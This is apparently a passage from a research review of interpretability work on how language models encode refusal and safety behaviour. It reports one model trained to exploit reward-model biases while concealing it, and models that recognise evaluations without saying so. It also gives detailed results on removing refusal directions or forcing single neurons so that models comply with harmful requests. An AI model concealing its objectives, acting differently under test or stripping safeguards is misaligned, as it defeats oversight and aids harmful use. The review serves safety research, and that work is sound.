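Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to check whether Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the reply as test-aware if the method's description of any token referred to an evaluation. The rate was 4% on ordinary coding sessions and exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, and steering the model toward or away from test awareness moved the rate in the expected direction. The absolute percentages mean little, because checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise them. In one evaluation, a blackmail scenario, the method flagged fewer replies than the number in which the model mentioned a test.

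A harder test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. One such bias was scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases, including this one, and to conceal that it was doing so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, it had to find the root cause of the model's odd habits: the model had learned that they exploited documented flaws in reward models.

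The autoencoder helped the investigator find the root cause without access to the training data, and also improved the investigator's results when all the data was available. An SAE trained on similarly general text didn't reliably help in either case. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the broader idea of reward-model bias. This suggests that a fixed dictionary can miss the concept an auditor needs.

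The autoencoder helped connect the odd habits to their cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number found. When the investigator had only the collection containing the invented study, a plain text search found the study almost immediately and the autoencoder added nothing. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model. That seems fair, since earlier rules had undervalued such evidence, but it favors tools like the autoencoder.

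The method still requires some choice of unit, because the results depend on which layer is read. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained just before the middle layer included reward-model bias, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through included only specific biases. Bigger models usually have more layers to choose from. The method also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens of text. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

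The descriptions are a poor choice for explaining a mechanism. They report what an activation contains at one point and can't show how the model computed it or how later layers combine it with other information. The verbalizer could also add inferences that aren't in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. They did this when Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator's result of 492 and reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and a trace of its SAE features supported this.

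The study's results on three Claude models don't show whether the method works better or worse on larger models. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for the two Haiku models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained useful information. The researchers warn against treating this as a comparison of scale, because the training budgets also differed.

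### Eleven kinds of refusal

Researchers can test this view in a more controlled way with refusal, because they can compare several behaviors inside one model. In a February 2026 study, Joad and colleagues built 11 categories from four public prompt collections.

| Reason for refusing | Categories | Collections |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or content policy | General harmful requests, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, other safety concerns | WildGuardMix, SorryBench, CoCoNot |
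| The model lacks the ability | Unsupported requests, requests that treat the model as human | CoCoNot |
| The request lacks information | Incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer | CoCoNot |
| No good reason | Innocent requests that look dangerous | XSTest |

The estimate of each category's direction was the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. Ten of the categories shared one pool of harmless prompts, so differences between their directions had to come from the prompts that call for a refusal.

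The modest cosine similarities between categories are unlikely to be sampling noise, even with only 32 prompts on each side. When the researchers repeated the estimate within each category using fresh prompts, the average similarities were 0.96 to 0.99. The directions also formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing abilities and missing information.

To find what the directions had in common, Joad and colleagues scored each SAE feature by how much more often it was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A feature active on 90% of the first group and 5% of the second would score 0.85. They kept the ten highest-scoring features for each category. The shared core included features for harmful requests, prohibited content and disinformation, while more specialized features covered legal disclaimers or short replies like "I don't understand".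 Several shared features received a label about harm when the researchers described them using SorryBench and a label about the model's abilities when they used CoCoNot, so an auditor who saw only one label could easily misread the feature.

When the safety direction was removed, refusals of safety-related requests collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the time on the four categories about missing abilities and missing information. Those refusals must depend partly on something else. The collapse is harder to interpret because, in a separate test on a mixed set of prompts, removing the direction for general harmful requests stopped only 1.8% of refusals in the Gemma model and 14.1% in the Llama model. In both tests, one direction didn't account for every kind of refusal, but the results suggest very different answers about how much of safety refusal it accounts for.

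Even so, the study supports the idea that purpose matters. Almost any of the 11 directions can make a model refuse more often, but someone who wants to stop refusals of innocent questions without affecting refusals of crime-related ones would need a unit that separates the two.

### Why a unit might work at 2B and fail at 70B

Suppose projecting out one direction stops a 2-billion-parameter model from refusing harmless questions, with few side effects, but the same method fails on a 70-billion-parameter model. The purpose is the same in both cases, so purpose alone can't explain the failure.

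A defender of the view could reply that the behavior has changed. The small model might refuse any question that contains the word "bomb", while the large one might take the context into account. This is plausible, but anyone could explain away any failure at 70 billion parameters in the same way. To make the view testable, its defenders would have to define the behavior in advance and in terms of the model's outputs, for example as refusing the same prompts at the same rate.

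A better reply is that the purpose sets the main criterion for a unit, and size affects how well each unit meets it. If explaining one token takes many more neurons in a large model than in a small one, as inneratom-ai's measurements suggest, neurons could be a tolerable unit for explanation in the small model but a hopeless one in the large model. A neuron in the large model might still be a good detector. This version of the view is more convincing, but it gives up the claim that size is the wrong variable, so a researcher would have to consider both size and purpose.

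Behavior can matter a great deal when size is constant, as Wang and colleagues found when they compared safety refusal with refusal on instruction. But something other than purpose, behavior and size must matter too. Joad and colleagues tested three models and removed each one's direction for innocent requests that look dangerous. This stopped 73.5% of refusals in the Qwen model, 32.9% in the Llama model and 4.0% in the Gemma model, although all three have 7 to 9 billion parameters and the purpose and the categories were the same. Steering also had uneven effects. Adding the direction for requests that treat the model as human made every sampled refusal in Gemma cite the model's own limits, while 64% of Qwen's replies cited safety. The models come from different developers, so differences in training or architecture are the most likely explanation.

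Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more. They think richer or more redundant circuitry in those models might separate the directions that work together in smaller ones. They could test this by estimating the same 11 directions in several sizes of one model family. If removing each direction stopped the same kinds of refusal at every size, behavior would be a better guide to the unit than size. If the pattern changed while the models still refused the same prompts, size would itself affect which unit is right.

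## How many neurons or directions carry refusal in larger models

Two studies from 2026 removed a single refusal direction from the same Qwen3 models and got almost opposite results. In one, the method stopped working somewhere between 4 and 8 billion parameters, while in the other it worked at every size tested, up to 70 billion. The first result is the best evidence that larger models need a bigger unit of analysis than a single direction, but only if it reflects the models themselves rather than the way the experiment was set up.

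### A direction that fails at 8 billion parameters

Thomas Winninger reports the first result in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (July 2026). He tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters as reasoning models, and Qwen2.5-7B as a non-reasoning comparison. He estimated the directions from pairs of prompts with similar topics and wording but different intentions, such as stealing customers' credit card details and securing them. The prompts were in a mix of English, French, Chinese and Japanese.

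Winninger's method, RFM, trains a flexible classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It then finds and ranks the directions in which a small change to the activations would most change the classifier's output. He removed the top one, three or five directions and compared the results with removing the ordinary difference-in-means direction. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests.

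| Model | Nothing removed | Difference in means | One RFM direction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |

Winninger concludes that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. The 8B results fit this well, since three directions did only slightly better there than one did at 4B. The 14B results are harder to interpret because going from three directions to five added only 2 percentage points, so either the model needs many more than five or the method found the wrong ones. The edits also lowered the 14B model's MMLU score. Winninger can't explain this but thinks it may be a limitation of the method. Directions that affect MMLU performance but barely affect refusal probably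 don't mainly encode refusal.

As a control, he removed up to ten random directions. This did not change the refusal rates of the 8B and 14B models, so noise doesn't explain the 8B results. But in the 1.7B model, random removals raised compliance from 22% to 45%. That model is easy to disrupt, and part of its 80% may have little to do with the refusal direction. The drop from 51% to 7% between the 4B and 8B models is therefore more informative.

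The number of directions needed also depended on the search method. In the 8B model, three RFM directions gave 62% compliance, while three directions from the refusal-cone method gave 28%. Leaving out the first RFM direction made the others much less effective. When Winninger added the directions to harmless prompts one at a time, only the first clearly caused refusals. The second caused a few refusals before the text turned into nonsense, and the other three did little or nothing.

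A single mechanism could produce this pattern. As with the counts of deception directions, the later directions may only be removing what an inaccurate first estimate missed.

### The same models with reasoning mode off

Kazemi and colleagues (May 2026) studied Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion. They report that changing a single neuron in each of the seven models was enough to make it answer most harmful requests. For comparison, they also projected out a single difference-in-means direction from each model, using Arditi and colleagues' method. The models then complied with an average of 93% of held-out test requests, and their MMLU scores fell by only 0.3 points.

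Both studies report compliance on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, which allows a rough comparison.

| One direction removed | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winninger, reasoning on | 80% | 51% | 7% | 6% |
| Kazemi and colleagues, reasoning off | 85% | 92% | 95% | 97% |

The second row rises slightly with size and stays high in the larger models, at 92% for Qwen3-32B and 94% for Llama-3.1-70B. Because the Qwen3 models are the same public ones as in the first study, parameter count alone can't explain why one direction failed there.

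### Reasoning mode as an explanation

Reasoning mode is the most obvious difference between the studies. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested its effect within a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They steered the model away from refusal along one direction on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

| Chain of thought | Steering | Compliance |
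|---|---|---|
| Original text, kept fixed | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Written anew under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Text from the previous row, reused | No | 48% |

The original reasoning helped maintain the refusal, because steering worked much better without it. Reasoning can also promote compliance, as the last row shows: when the reasoning was written under steering, the model complied almost half the time after the steering stopped. One direction therefore appears to be enough to override refusal in this model if the model writes new reasoning, but not if the original reasoning is kept fixed.

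However, this makes Winninger's result more puzzling. His edited models wrote new reasoning, as in the condition where Yang and colleagues reached 94%. His two smaller Qwen3 models also reasoned, and removing one direction had a large effect on them. Reasoning could explain the drop only if it protected the larger models much more than the smaller ones. That's possible, because a larger model might reason better about whether a request is harmful. But Yang and colleagues tested only one model, so their results can't show whether this happens.

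In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen3-14B as a reasoning model and found that removing one direction raised its compliance from 11% to 91%. Winninger got 6% from the same model. Neither size nor having a reasoning mode easily explains a gap that large.

### Prompts, judges and layers

The choice of direction is a better candidate explanation. Zhao, Fu and colleagues chose theirs for its effect on refusal. Winninger chose layers and settings by how well his classifier separated harmful requests from harmless ones, a procedure he calls "extremely basic". A direction that separates the requests well may not control refusal, because a model can represent harmfulness along one direction and refusal along another. If these two directions are further apart in larger models, Winninger's procedure would work at 4B and fail at 14B even if one direction controlled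 refusal in both. Larger size would then make that direction harder to find without changing the number of directions.

The prompts could contribute to this, because Kazemi and colleagues compared harmful requests with unrelated everyday instructions, while Winninger's pairs differed mainly in intent. Matching the pairs removes accidental differences in topic, which is usually an advantage, but it also changes what the average difference captures. Winninger found that simple probes trained on a narrower, mostly English collection were more than 95% accurate, while probes trained on his own prompts did much worse. A direction estimated from his prompts may therefore be less precise.

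The number of layers edited may matter too. Winninger edited selected layers, while the method Kazemi and colleagues used acts on every layer. If the unedited layers can write the refusal signal back into the residual stream, editing only some layers could fail even in a model where the same direction controls refusal throughout. Numerical precision also differed. Winninger compressed the models to 4 bits per weight to run them on a laptop, which might have made the estimates less accurate.

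Problems with the judges are real but could not explain the gap. Winninger used a lenient judge and a strict one, which agreed on 84% of replies, and he considers measurement the main weakness of the study. He asks, for example, how to score a model that agrees to explain how to build a bomb but gives soap as the main ingredient. Under his strict standard, some replies that Kazemi and colleagues would count as compliance would be failures. But he reports a range of only 2 to 12% for the 8B model with one direction removed, far below 95%.

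I would put most weight on how the directions were chosen and applied, because the 91% result came from one of the models in which Winninger's method failed.

### An experiment to separate size from reasoning

A direct test would run each Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off, keeping everything else the same. Let C(N, m) be the compliance rate after removing one direction from a model of size N in mode m. The quantity of interest is

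D = [C(1.7B, on) − C(14B, on)] − [C(1.7B, off) − C(14B, off)]

The two studies' numbers give (80 − 6) − (85 − 97), or 86 points, where the first bracket is the decline with size when the model reasons and the second is the decline when it doesn't. This difference would be strong evidence that reasoning makes a single direction fail in larger models if one group had produced all four numbers with one method, but it also includes the effects of different prompts, judges, layers and directions.

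The researchers would need to estimate the direction separately in each mode. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that many attention heads in Qwen3-4B attend to different parts of the prompt depending on the mode, so a direction estimated in one mode might work poorly in the other. They should choose each direction by its effect on refusal in a separate set of requests, and test one to five directions. They should also include a condition with fixed reasoning, as Yang and colleagues did, to separate the effects of the activations and the text.

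If one direction fails in the larger models with reasoning both on and off, size is the more likely explanation. If it fails only with reasoning on, the effect depends on reasoning. If it works in every case, Winninger's result probably came from his choice of directions or layers. The models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters are the best place to start, because they all learned from larger models by distillation.

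*DeclineCraft* (2026) is a precedent for comparing modes within one model. It tested 13 models on the same unanswerable questions with reasoning on and off. When the models could draw on retrieved documents, reasoning raised the rate of correctly declining to answer by an average of 11.6 percentage points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average amount in the other seven. Declining an unanswerable question is different from refusing a harmful request, but these opposite effects are a good reason to repeat the experiment outside the Qwen3 family.

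Switching reasoning off also may not stop a model from reasoning, since it can still work through the problem in its answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) deals with this by comparing six settings that range from encouraging reasoning to strongly suppressing it. A study of refusal should at least check whether the supposedly direct answers contain reasoning.

### Detection by one neuron, before and after safety training

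Kazemi and colleagues also tested whether the neuron they identified in each model could detect harmful requests without any intervention. They used XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 safe prompts, many of the safe ones written to look dangerous. The neuron's AUROC was 0.85 in Qwen3-1.7B, between 0.90 and 0.91 in the four larger Qwen3 models, 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.91 in the 70B version. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a dedicated safety classifier, scored 0.975.

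In Qwen3, model size made almost no difference to detection above 4 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a single neuron can carry a useful signal in a large model, but that doesn't make it a good safety filter. Based on the figures for the 70B model, its neuron would catch 176 of the 200 harmful prompts but also flag about 52 of the 250 safe ones, compared with about 9 for Llama Guard. The neuron's counts are somewhat optimistic because Kazemi and colleagues report results at the best threshold.

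Kazemi and colleagues looked at the same neurons in the base versions of the four smaller Qwen3 models, before safety training. The neurons already largely separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In the three smallest models, they were active on harmful words in the request, such as "bomb", while in the 14B model they were active at the beginning of the reply. After safety training, all of these neurons responded at the end of the prompt, just before the model's answer. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the training changed when the neurons respond and connected them to refusal, rather than creating them from nothing.

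That seems plausible, although the neuron's activity in a base model doesn't show that it affected the model's behavior. Labunets found no direction that worked as a refusal direction under the standard method in the base version of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but did find one in the version after the first stage of instruction training. Both findings make sense if a model learns to recognize harmful content early and learns to act on it later.

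It is less clear what these neurons represent. In ordinary text, the neurons in four of the Qwen3 models responded most strongly to sexual or age-restricted material. The neuron in the 70B Llama model responded to people conspiring or orchestrating crimes. Both descriptions are narrower than the range of requests the neurons detect, so relying on them would probably lead someone to underestimate the neurons' role in refusal. Kazemi and colleagues also found two other neurons in Qwen3-14B that were sufficient to affect refusal, one of them related to breaking and enforcing rules.

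### Counts of safety neurons

If refusal spreads out with scale, larger models should contain more neurons that contribute to it. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted such neurons in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models had 2 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used probes to narrow about a million candidates per model to around 2,000. They counted a candidate as a safety neuron if replacing its activation with its average on safe requests made the model less likely to begin a refusal, and clearly more so than the same change to control neurons.

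They repeated the search twice, each time holding all previously found neurons at their safe averages. This exposed backup neurons that a single search would miss. The first round found only 38 to 78% of the final total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

Each model had between 48 and 130 safety neurons for text, less than 0.01% of its neurons. Ablating them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests similar to those used to find the neurons, and by 2 to 21 points on a different set of requests. The researchers conclude that the count doesn't grow with model size, but the results for the three Qwen3-VL models are a reason to treat that conclusion with some caution.

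| Model | Safety neurons | Drop in refusals, similar requests | Drop, different collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 33.0 points | 21.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 15.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 14.5 points | 4.5 points |

The 32B model had fewer safety neurons than the 8B one, but ablating them did much less than ablating 48 neurons in the 2B model, possibly because the search found a smaller part of the refusal mechanism in the larger models. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the intervention test on a fixed number of top-ranked candidates, which could keep the counts similar even if the true numbers grew. In another test, which paired direct harmful requests with various images or none, the drops were 87, 11 and 27 points for the 2B, 8B and 32B models, so the trend isn't consistent.

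In some models, ablating the neurons mostly removed stock refusal phrases, and the model still declined in other words. The researchers had selected the neurons by measuring the probability that a reply would start like a typical refusal. The main results use a judge model that should recognize the reworded replies as refusals, but the selection may still have favored neurons that control wording.

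Other studies report very different numbers. *SafeEvo* (2026) silenced between 7,677 and 10,376 MLP entries in three models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Explicit refusals of harmful requests fell from 55% to zero in Llama-3-8B and from 61% to under 1% in Qwen2.5-7B. Silencing random sets of the same size also lowered the Qwen model's rate substantially, to 23%. *Tripwire* (2026) fixed in advance the number of safety neurons to select at 2,500 in each of three models, so that figure doesn't measure how many there are.

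In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used "neuron" to mean a row or column of the attention weights, so their counts aren't comparable with counts of MLP neurons. They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the model's output. In each layer, they selected the top 3% for jailbreak prompts, excluding any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary prompts. Masking these neurons in Qwen3-8B raised average compliance across several languages from 15.6% to 41.5%, while masking random neurons had almost no effect.

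They then identified the safety neurons that other languages share with English, which made up less than 0.3% of the total. Masking these raised compliance in the other languages from 18.1% to 27.6%. Languages with fewer safety neurons tended to have higher compliance rates even before masking. Both models in the study have 8 billion parameters, so it can't show an effect of size, but the count can vary within a single model depending on the language of the request.

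| Source | What it counts | Number per model | What determines the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | MLP and attention channels | 48 to 130 | A statistical test on a fixed number of candidates |
| *Tripwire* | Safety neurons | 2,500 | A budget |
| *SafeEvo* | MLP entries | 7,677 to 10,376 | A cutoff in a ranking |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rows and columns of attention weights | Under 0.3% shared with English | The top 3% in each layer, minus those important for ordinary prompts |

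Comparing counts from different rows does not isolate the effect of scale. A fairer measure would be the number of neurons that researchers have to silence to halve the refusal rate, with neurons ranked by the same method in every model. They would also need to report that number as a share of all neurons.

### Silencing many neurons and forcing one

Kazemi and colleagues found that one neuron is enough, while other studies needed a hundred or ten thousand, largely because the interventions differed. Silencing a neuron removes only its own contribution, whereas forcing it to an extreme value adds a large push that the neuron would never normally produce and that can cancel the contributions of many others.

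Suppose a model refuses when a signal is above 60, and 100 neurons each contribute 1 to that signal on a harmful request. Silencing one neuron lowers the total from 100 to 99, and the model still refuses. An experimenter would have to silence 40 neurons to bring the total down to 60 and stop the refusal. Forcing a single neuron to contribute −39 instead of 1 would have the same effect.

Suppose a larger model has 1,000 such neurons, each contributing 0.1. The experimenter has to silence 400 of them, but forcing still takes only one neuron, at −39.9. The forcing experiment therefore gives the same result in both models, even though the larger model spreads the mechanism over ten times as many neurons. The experimenter would detect this difference only by also recording how far the neuron had to move compared with its normal range.

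The result shows that individual neurons can affect the refusal mechanism at every size tested, up to 70 billion parameters, which matters for anyone protecting open models. It doesn't show that one neuron normally produces most of a model's refusal behavior. The same caution applies to directions, since Joad and colleagues found that different refusal directions had nearly the same effect when added but not when removed.

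Silencing a neuron can hide its importance because other neurons can take over its role. Silencing thousands of neurons can also damage the model in ways unrelated to safety. Replacing activations with their average on safe requests, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did, reduces this damage because it keeps each neuron within its normal range.

### Repetitive refusals as a rival to size

Labunets (August 2026) offers an explanation for low-dimensional refusal that doesn't involve size. When a model learns to refuse, training pushes its final activation in a direction that depends on the first token of the example refusal. The gradient of the training loss on that token is

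g = W(p − e)

where W contains a vector for each token in the vocabulary, p is the model's predicted probabilities and e is a list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Training moves the activation in the opposite direction to g. If every refusal begins with "I", then e is the same in every example and the pushes share a large common component.

Labunets proves that the stable rank of the first-token targets, a measure of how many directions they effectively occupy, is

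stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common first token)

The stable rank of the training targets is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I", and 16 if there are 16 equally common first tokens. The model's activations are much less spread out, with stable ranks of around 1 to 3, so Labunets had to test whether varied targets make any difference to the model's refusals.

The first test used the finished OLMo model, without further training. Labunets formed nine groups of 80 harmful prompts that the model refused, with one to 16 different first tokens in each group's refusals. Groups with more first tokens had activations with higher stable ranks, and removing a single direction had less effect on those groups. This is only a correlation, because the prompts also differed between groups.

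The second test is more convincing. Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Labunets stopped training each copy when it refused about 60% of the questions, so that all the copies had similar refusal rates before a direction was removed. Copies trained on more varied first tokens had higher stable ranks, and removing one direction reduced their refusals less. The copies were all the same size, so something other than size can make removing a single direction less effective.

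Both tests used one small model and short lists of English prompts. Labunets also estimated each direction from the prompts he tested it on, and didn't try removing several directions. The experiments therefore don't show whether varied refusals would resist a larger intervention, or how much the effect would matter in a model with 70 billion parameters. The theory covers training on example refusals but not reinforcement learning, which developers also use to shape refusals.

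Labunets' account can explain the Qwen3 results only if the larger models refuse in more varied ways or learned from more varied examples. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how 16 models phrase their refusals, including the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3, and report systematic differences between model sizes, families and reasoning modes. These differences don't necessarily mean that larger models' refusals are more varied. If the larger models relied more on stock apologies, for example, a single direction should work better in them under Labunets' account, not worse.

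Winninger notes that in reasoning mode, Qwen3 starts its chain of thought with "Okay" whether or not it will refuse. The first token then can't distinguish refusal from compliance, so the model has to learn the difference from later text, which probably varies more. If Labunets is right, a single direction should therefore work less well with reasoning on. But this should also be true of small models, and removing one direction from Qwen3-4B still raised compliance from 2% to 51%.

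## Whether SAE features isolate safety behavior better in larger models

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. They found features related to deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. This raised hopes for safety because earlier SAEs had mostly been trained on small models, and many researchers had doubted that the method would work on large ones.

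Researchers can find a feature for deception without being able to control deception through it. If SAE features isolate a safety behavior, switching off a few of them should change that behavior with fewer side effects than pushing the whole residual stream along one direction. If this advantage grows with model size, SAE features would be a better unit of analysis for larger models. The most direct test so far covers models from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and its results depend heavily on what the researchers compare the features with.

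### How to compare features with a direction

In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B and the three sizes of Gemma 2. In each model, they estimated a refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts the model refused with harmful prompts it answered. They then compared two ways of suppressing that direction. The first pushes the residual stream against it. The second ranks the SAE features of a single layer by how closely they align with it, then switches off the top 50 to 3,200. Because both methods target the same direction, the comparison tests whether intervening on features is more precise.

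The SAE for the 9B model has about 16,000 features, so switching off 1,600 removes about a tenth of them.

A weak intervention looks cleaner than a strong one, so researchers have to match the strength of the two methods before comparing them. They can choose settings that produce equal amounts of harmful compliance and compare the damage to other abilities. They can also choose settings that change the residual stream by the same amount, relative to its normal length, and compare the compliance that results.

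Two interventions with the same direction and total size can have different effects if one acts on every layer and the other on only one, so matching total size isn't enough for a fair comparison. Suppose a model has 40 layers and refuses if a signal in the residual stream is above 2 at layer 20. A harmful request sets the signal to 5, and the experimenter can apply a total push of 4. Applying all of it at layer 20 lowers the signal to 1, so the model complies. Spreading it evenly gives each layer a push of 0.1, which lowers the signal only to 3 by layer 20. The model refuses, and the pushes at later layers don't change that.

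Luo and colleagues therefore also matched by layer, applying the push only in the SAE's layer. Finally, they matched by basis, restricting the push to the directions available to the SAE method, which are those in the subspace spanned by the chosen features.

A reply counted as harmful compliance only if a safety classifier labeled it unsafe and an automatic check found it coherent. The check looks for signs of broken text, such as repeated phrases. With 3,200 features switched off in the 9B model, only 31% of replies were coherent. One person read 30 of the replies labeled both unsafe and incoherent, and judged all of them to be broken text rather than harmful help. A second classifier also assessed whether replies carried out the harmful request.

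### Results from 2 to 27 billion parameters

The first two columns of results compare the SAE method with a perturbation applied across all layers. The perturbations are about the same size for the first three models.

| Model | Difference in harmful compliance | Difference in ability scores | With the push in the SAE's layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +6 to +17 points | MMLU −12 to −19, GSM8K −44 to −50 | Not tested |
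| Llama-3.1-8B | +30 to +38 points | Little change, except GSM8K −6 at the largest size | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | +7 to +10 points | Little change, except MMLU −3 and GSM8K −9 at the largest size | −3 to −29 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% against 43% at each method's best setting | Not measurable | Not tested |

At 2B, the apparent advantage of switching off features was mostly a judging error. With 1,600 features off, the first classifier labeled 47.7% of replies as harmful compliance and the second labeled 0.8%. Their results were much closer for the all-layer push, at 42.3% and 36.3%. They also agreed closely on the Llama model, which received prompts from the same source, so the prompts are unlikely to explain the disagreement at 2B. The large drop in mathematics scores suggests that switching off the features damaged the small model overall.

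At 9B, the two methods tied when Luo and colleagues matched them by effect. The SAE method looked better when they matched the total perturbation, but worse when they also matched the layer. At the largest size, switching off features produced 21% compliance, compared with 50% for the push in the same layer and 41% for the push restricted to the features' subspace. The chosen features could represent 68 to 84% of the refusal direction's length, so the SAE hadn't simply missed the direction.

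A more likely reason for the reversal is that many of the features have little to do with refusal. The 50 top-ranked features were clearly more active on refused prompts than on answered ones, while those ranked from 2,401 to 3,200 were about equally active on both. Switching off the lower-ranked features changes the stream but has little effect on refusal. Using only the best feature doesn't work either, because no single feature raised compliance above 4%. *REINS* (2026), a paper on strengthening refusal with SAE features, similarly describes editing one feature as too small an intervention for a refusal signal spread across layers.

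Developers usually want to strengthen refusal, and the refusal direction again did this better than SAE features. Without intervention, the 9B model complied with 91% of a set of harmful prompts. Adding the refusal direction brought this below 30% and lowered the model's GSM8K score by 3 points, while amplifying refusal features to get the same reduction lowered it by 19 points.

### Why the 27B result does not establish a trend

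The SAE method had its best result on the 27B model. Switching off 1,600 features produced 75% compliance, and 98% of the replies were coherent. The weakest all-layer push produced 43% compliance with 88% coherence, and stronger pushes mostly produced broken text. But Luo and colleagues compared the features only with the all-layer push. Features had also beaten that push at 9B, but their advantage disappeared when the push was applied at the same layer as the features. The advantage at 27B might also disappear in a layer-matched comparison.

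The perturbations also differed in size at 27B. The weakest push changed the stream by 0.60 of its normal length, while the 1,600 features changed it by 0.28. A push less than half as strong might have kept the text coherent and still worked.

The all-layer baseline also appears to have been weak. In the Llama model it never raised compliance above 5.7%, which Luo and colleagues attribute to how that model represents refusal. But Kazemi and colleagues projected a single direction out of seven models, including this one, and reached an average compliance of 93%. The Llama model's refusals are therefore not as resistant to an intervention on one direction as the 5.7% suggests. Kazemi and colleagues estimated the direction from harmful and everyday requests and removed the existing component. Luo and colleagues estimated theirs from two sets of harmful prompts and added a vector of fixed size.

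Side effects at 27B are unknown. The researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, and it answered only 12% of the GSM8K questions correctly before any intervention, so its score had little room to fall.

The drop in side effects between 2B and 9B is better evidence that features improve with size, because the method damaged the small model badly and the larger one much less. At 9B, switching off 800 features in any one of the five layers that the researchers tried left ability scores almost unchanged. But the prompts for the two models came from different sources, and the 2B result rests on a single SAE, the choice of which could matter a lot. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 SAEs from the same layer and found that neither sparsity nor reconstruction error reliably predicted how well steering with them worked. An unusually good SAE at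 27B or an unusually bad one at 2B could therefore be mistaken for an effect of model size.

Other researchers are more optimistic about steering with SAEs in general. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Evidence from larger models is scarce. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026) still lists two experiments as future work, one comparing SAE features with ordinary directions and one using a 70-billion-parameter model.

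### Refusal features that take over

Switching features off can also mislead researchers if other features take their place. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, found signs of this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They started with the features most aligned with a refusal direction and removed those that made little difference, leaving 2,538 in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Switching off these features made Gemma comply with 33% of 861 harmful prompts and Llama with 70%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen active features had almost no effect.

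Many of these important features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts where they mattered. Switching off an inactive feature should do nothing, but compliance fell to 12% in Gemma and 43% in Llama when these features were not switched off with the others. Some of them became active once the others were switched off and helped restore the refusal.

This is more direct evidence of backups for refusal than the self-repair studies provide, which mostly used simpler tasks. About 65% of the important features were inactive in the 2B model and 70% in the 8B one, but the two models come from different developers, so the difference doesn't show that larger models have more backups.

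The difference between Gemma's 2,538 features and Llama's 110 is no better evidence about the effect of model size. Prakash and colleagues considered up to 200 features per layer in Gemma but only about 10 in Llama, where removing more produced broken text, so Llama's total was bound to be lower.

The role of the backup features is also unclear. In Llama, 74% of them activated on chat-format tokens, nearly always the marker that opens the text. Activations at that marker are abnormally large, and Luo and colleagues had to exclude it when they calibrated their Llama SAE. Some apparent backups may therefore be reactions to a disturbance at an unusual token. A test in Gemma, though, suggests that at least some are related to refusal. When the researchers forced these features to be active and asked about the benefits of meditation, the model replied that meditation is illegal and refused to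 answer.

### Using a base model's SAE on its chat version

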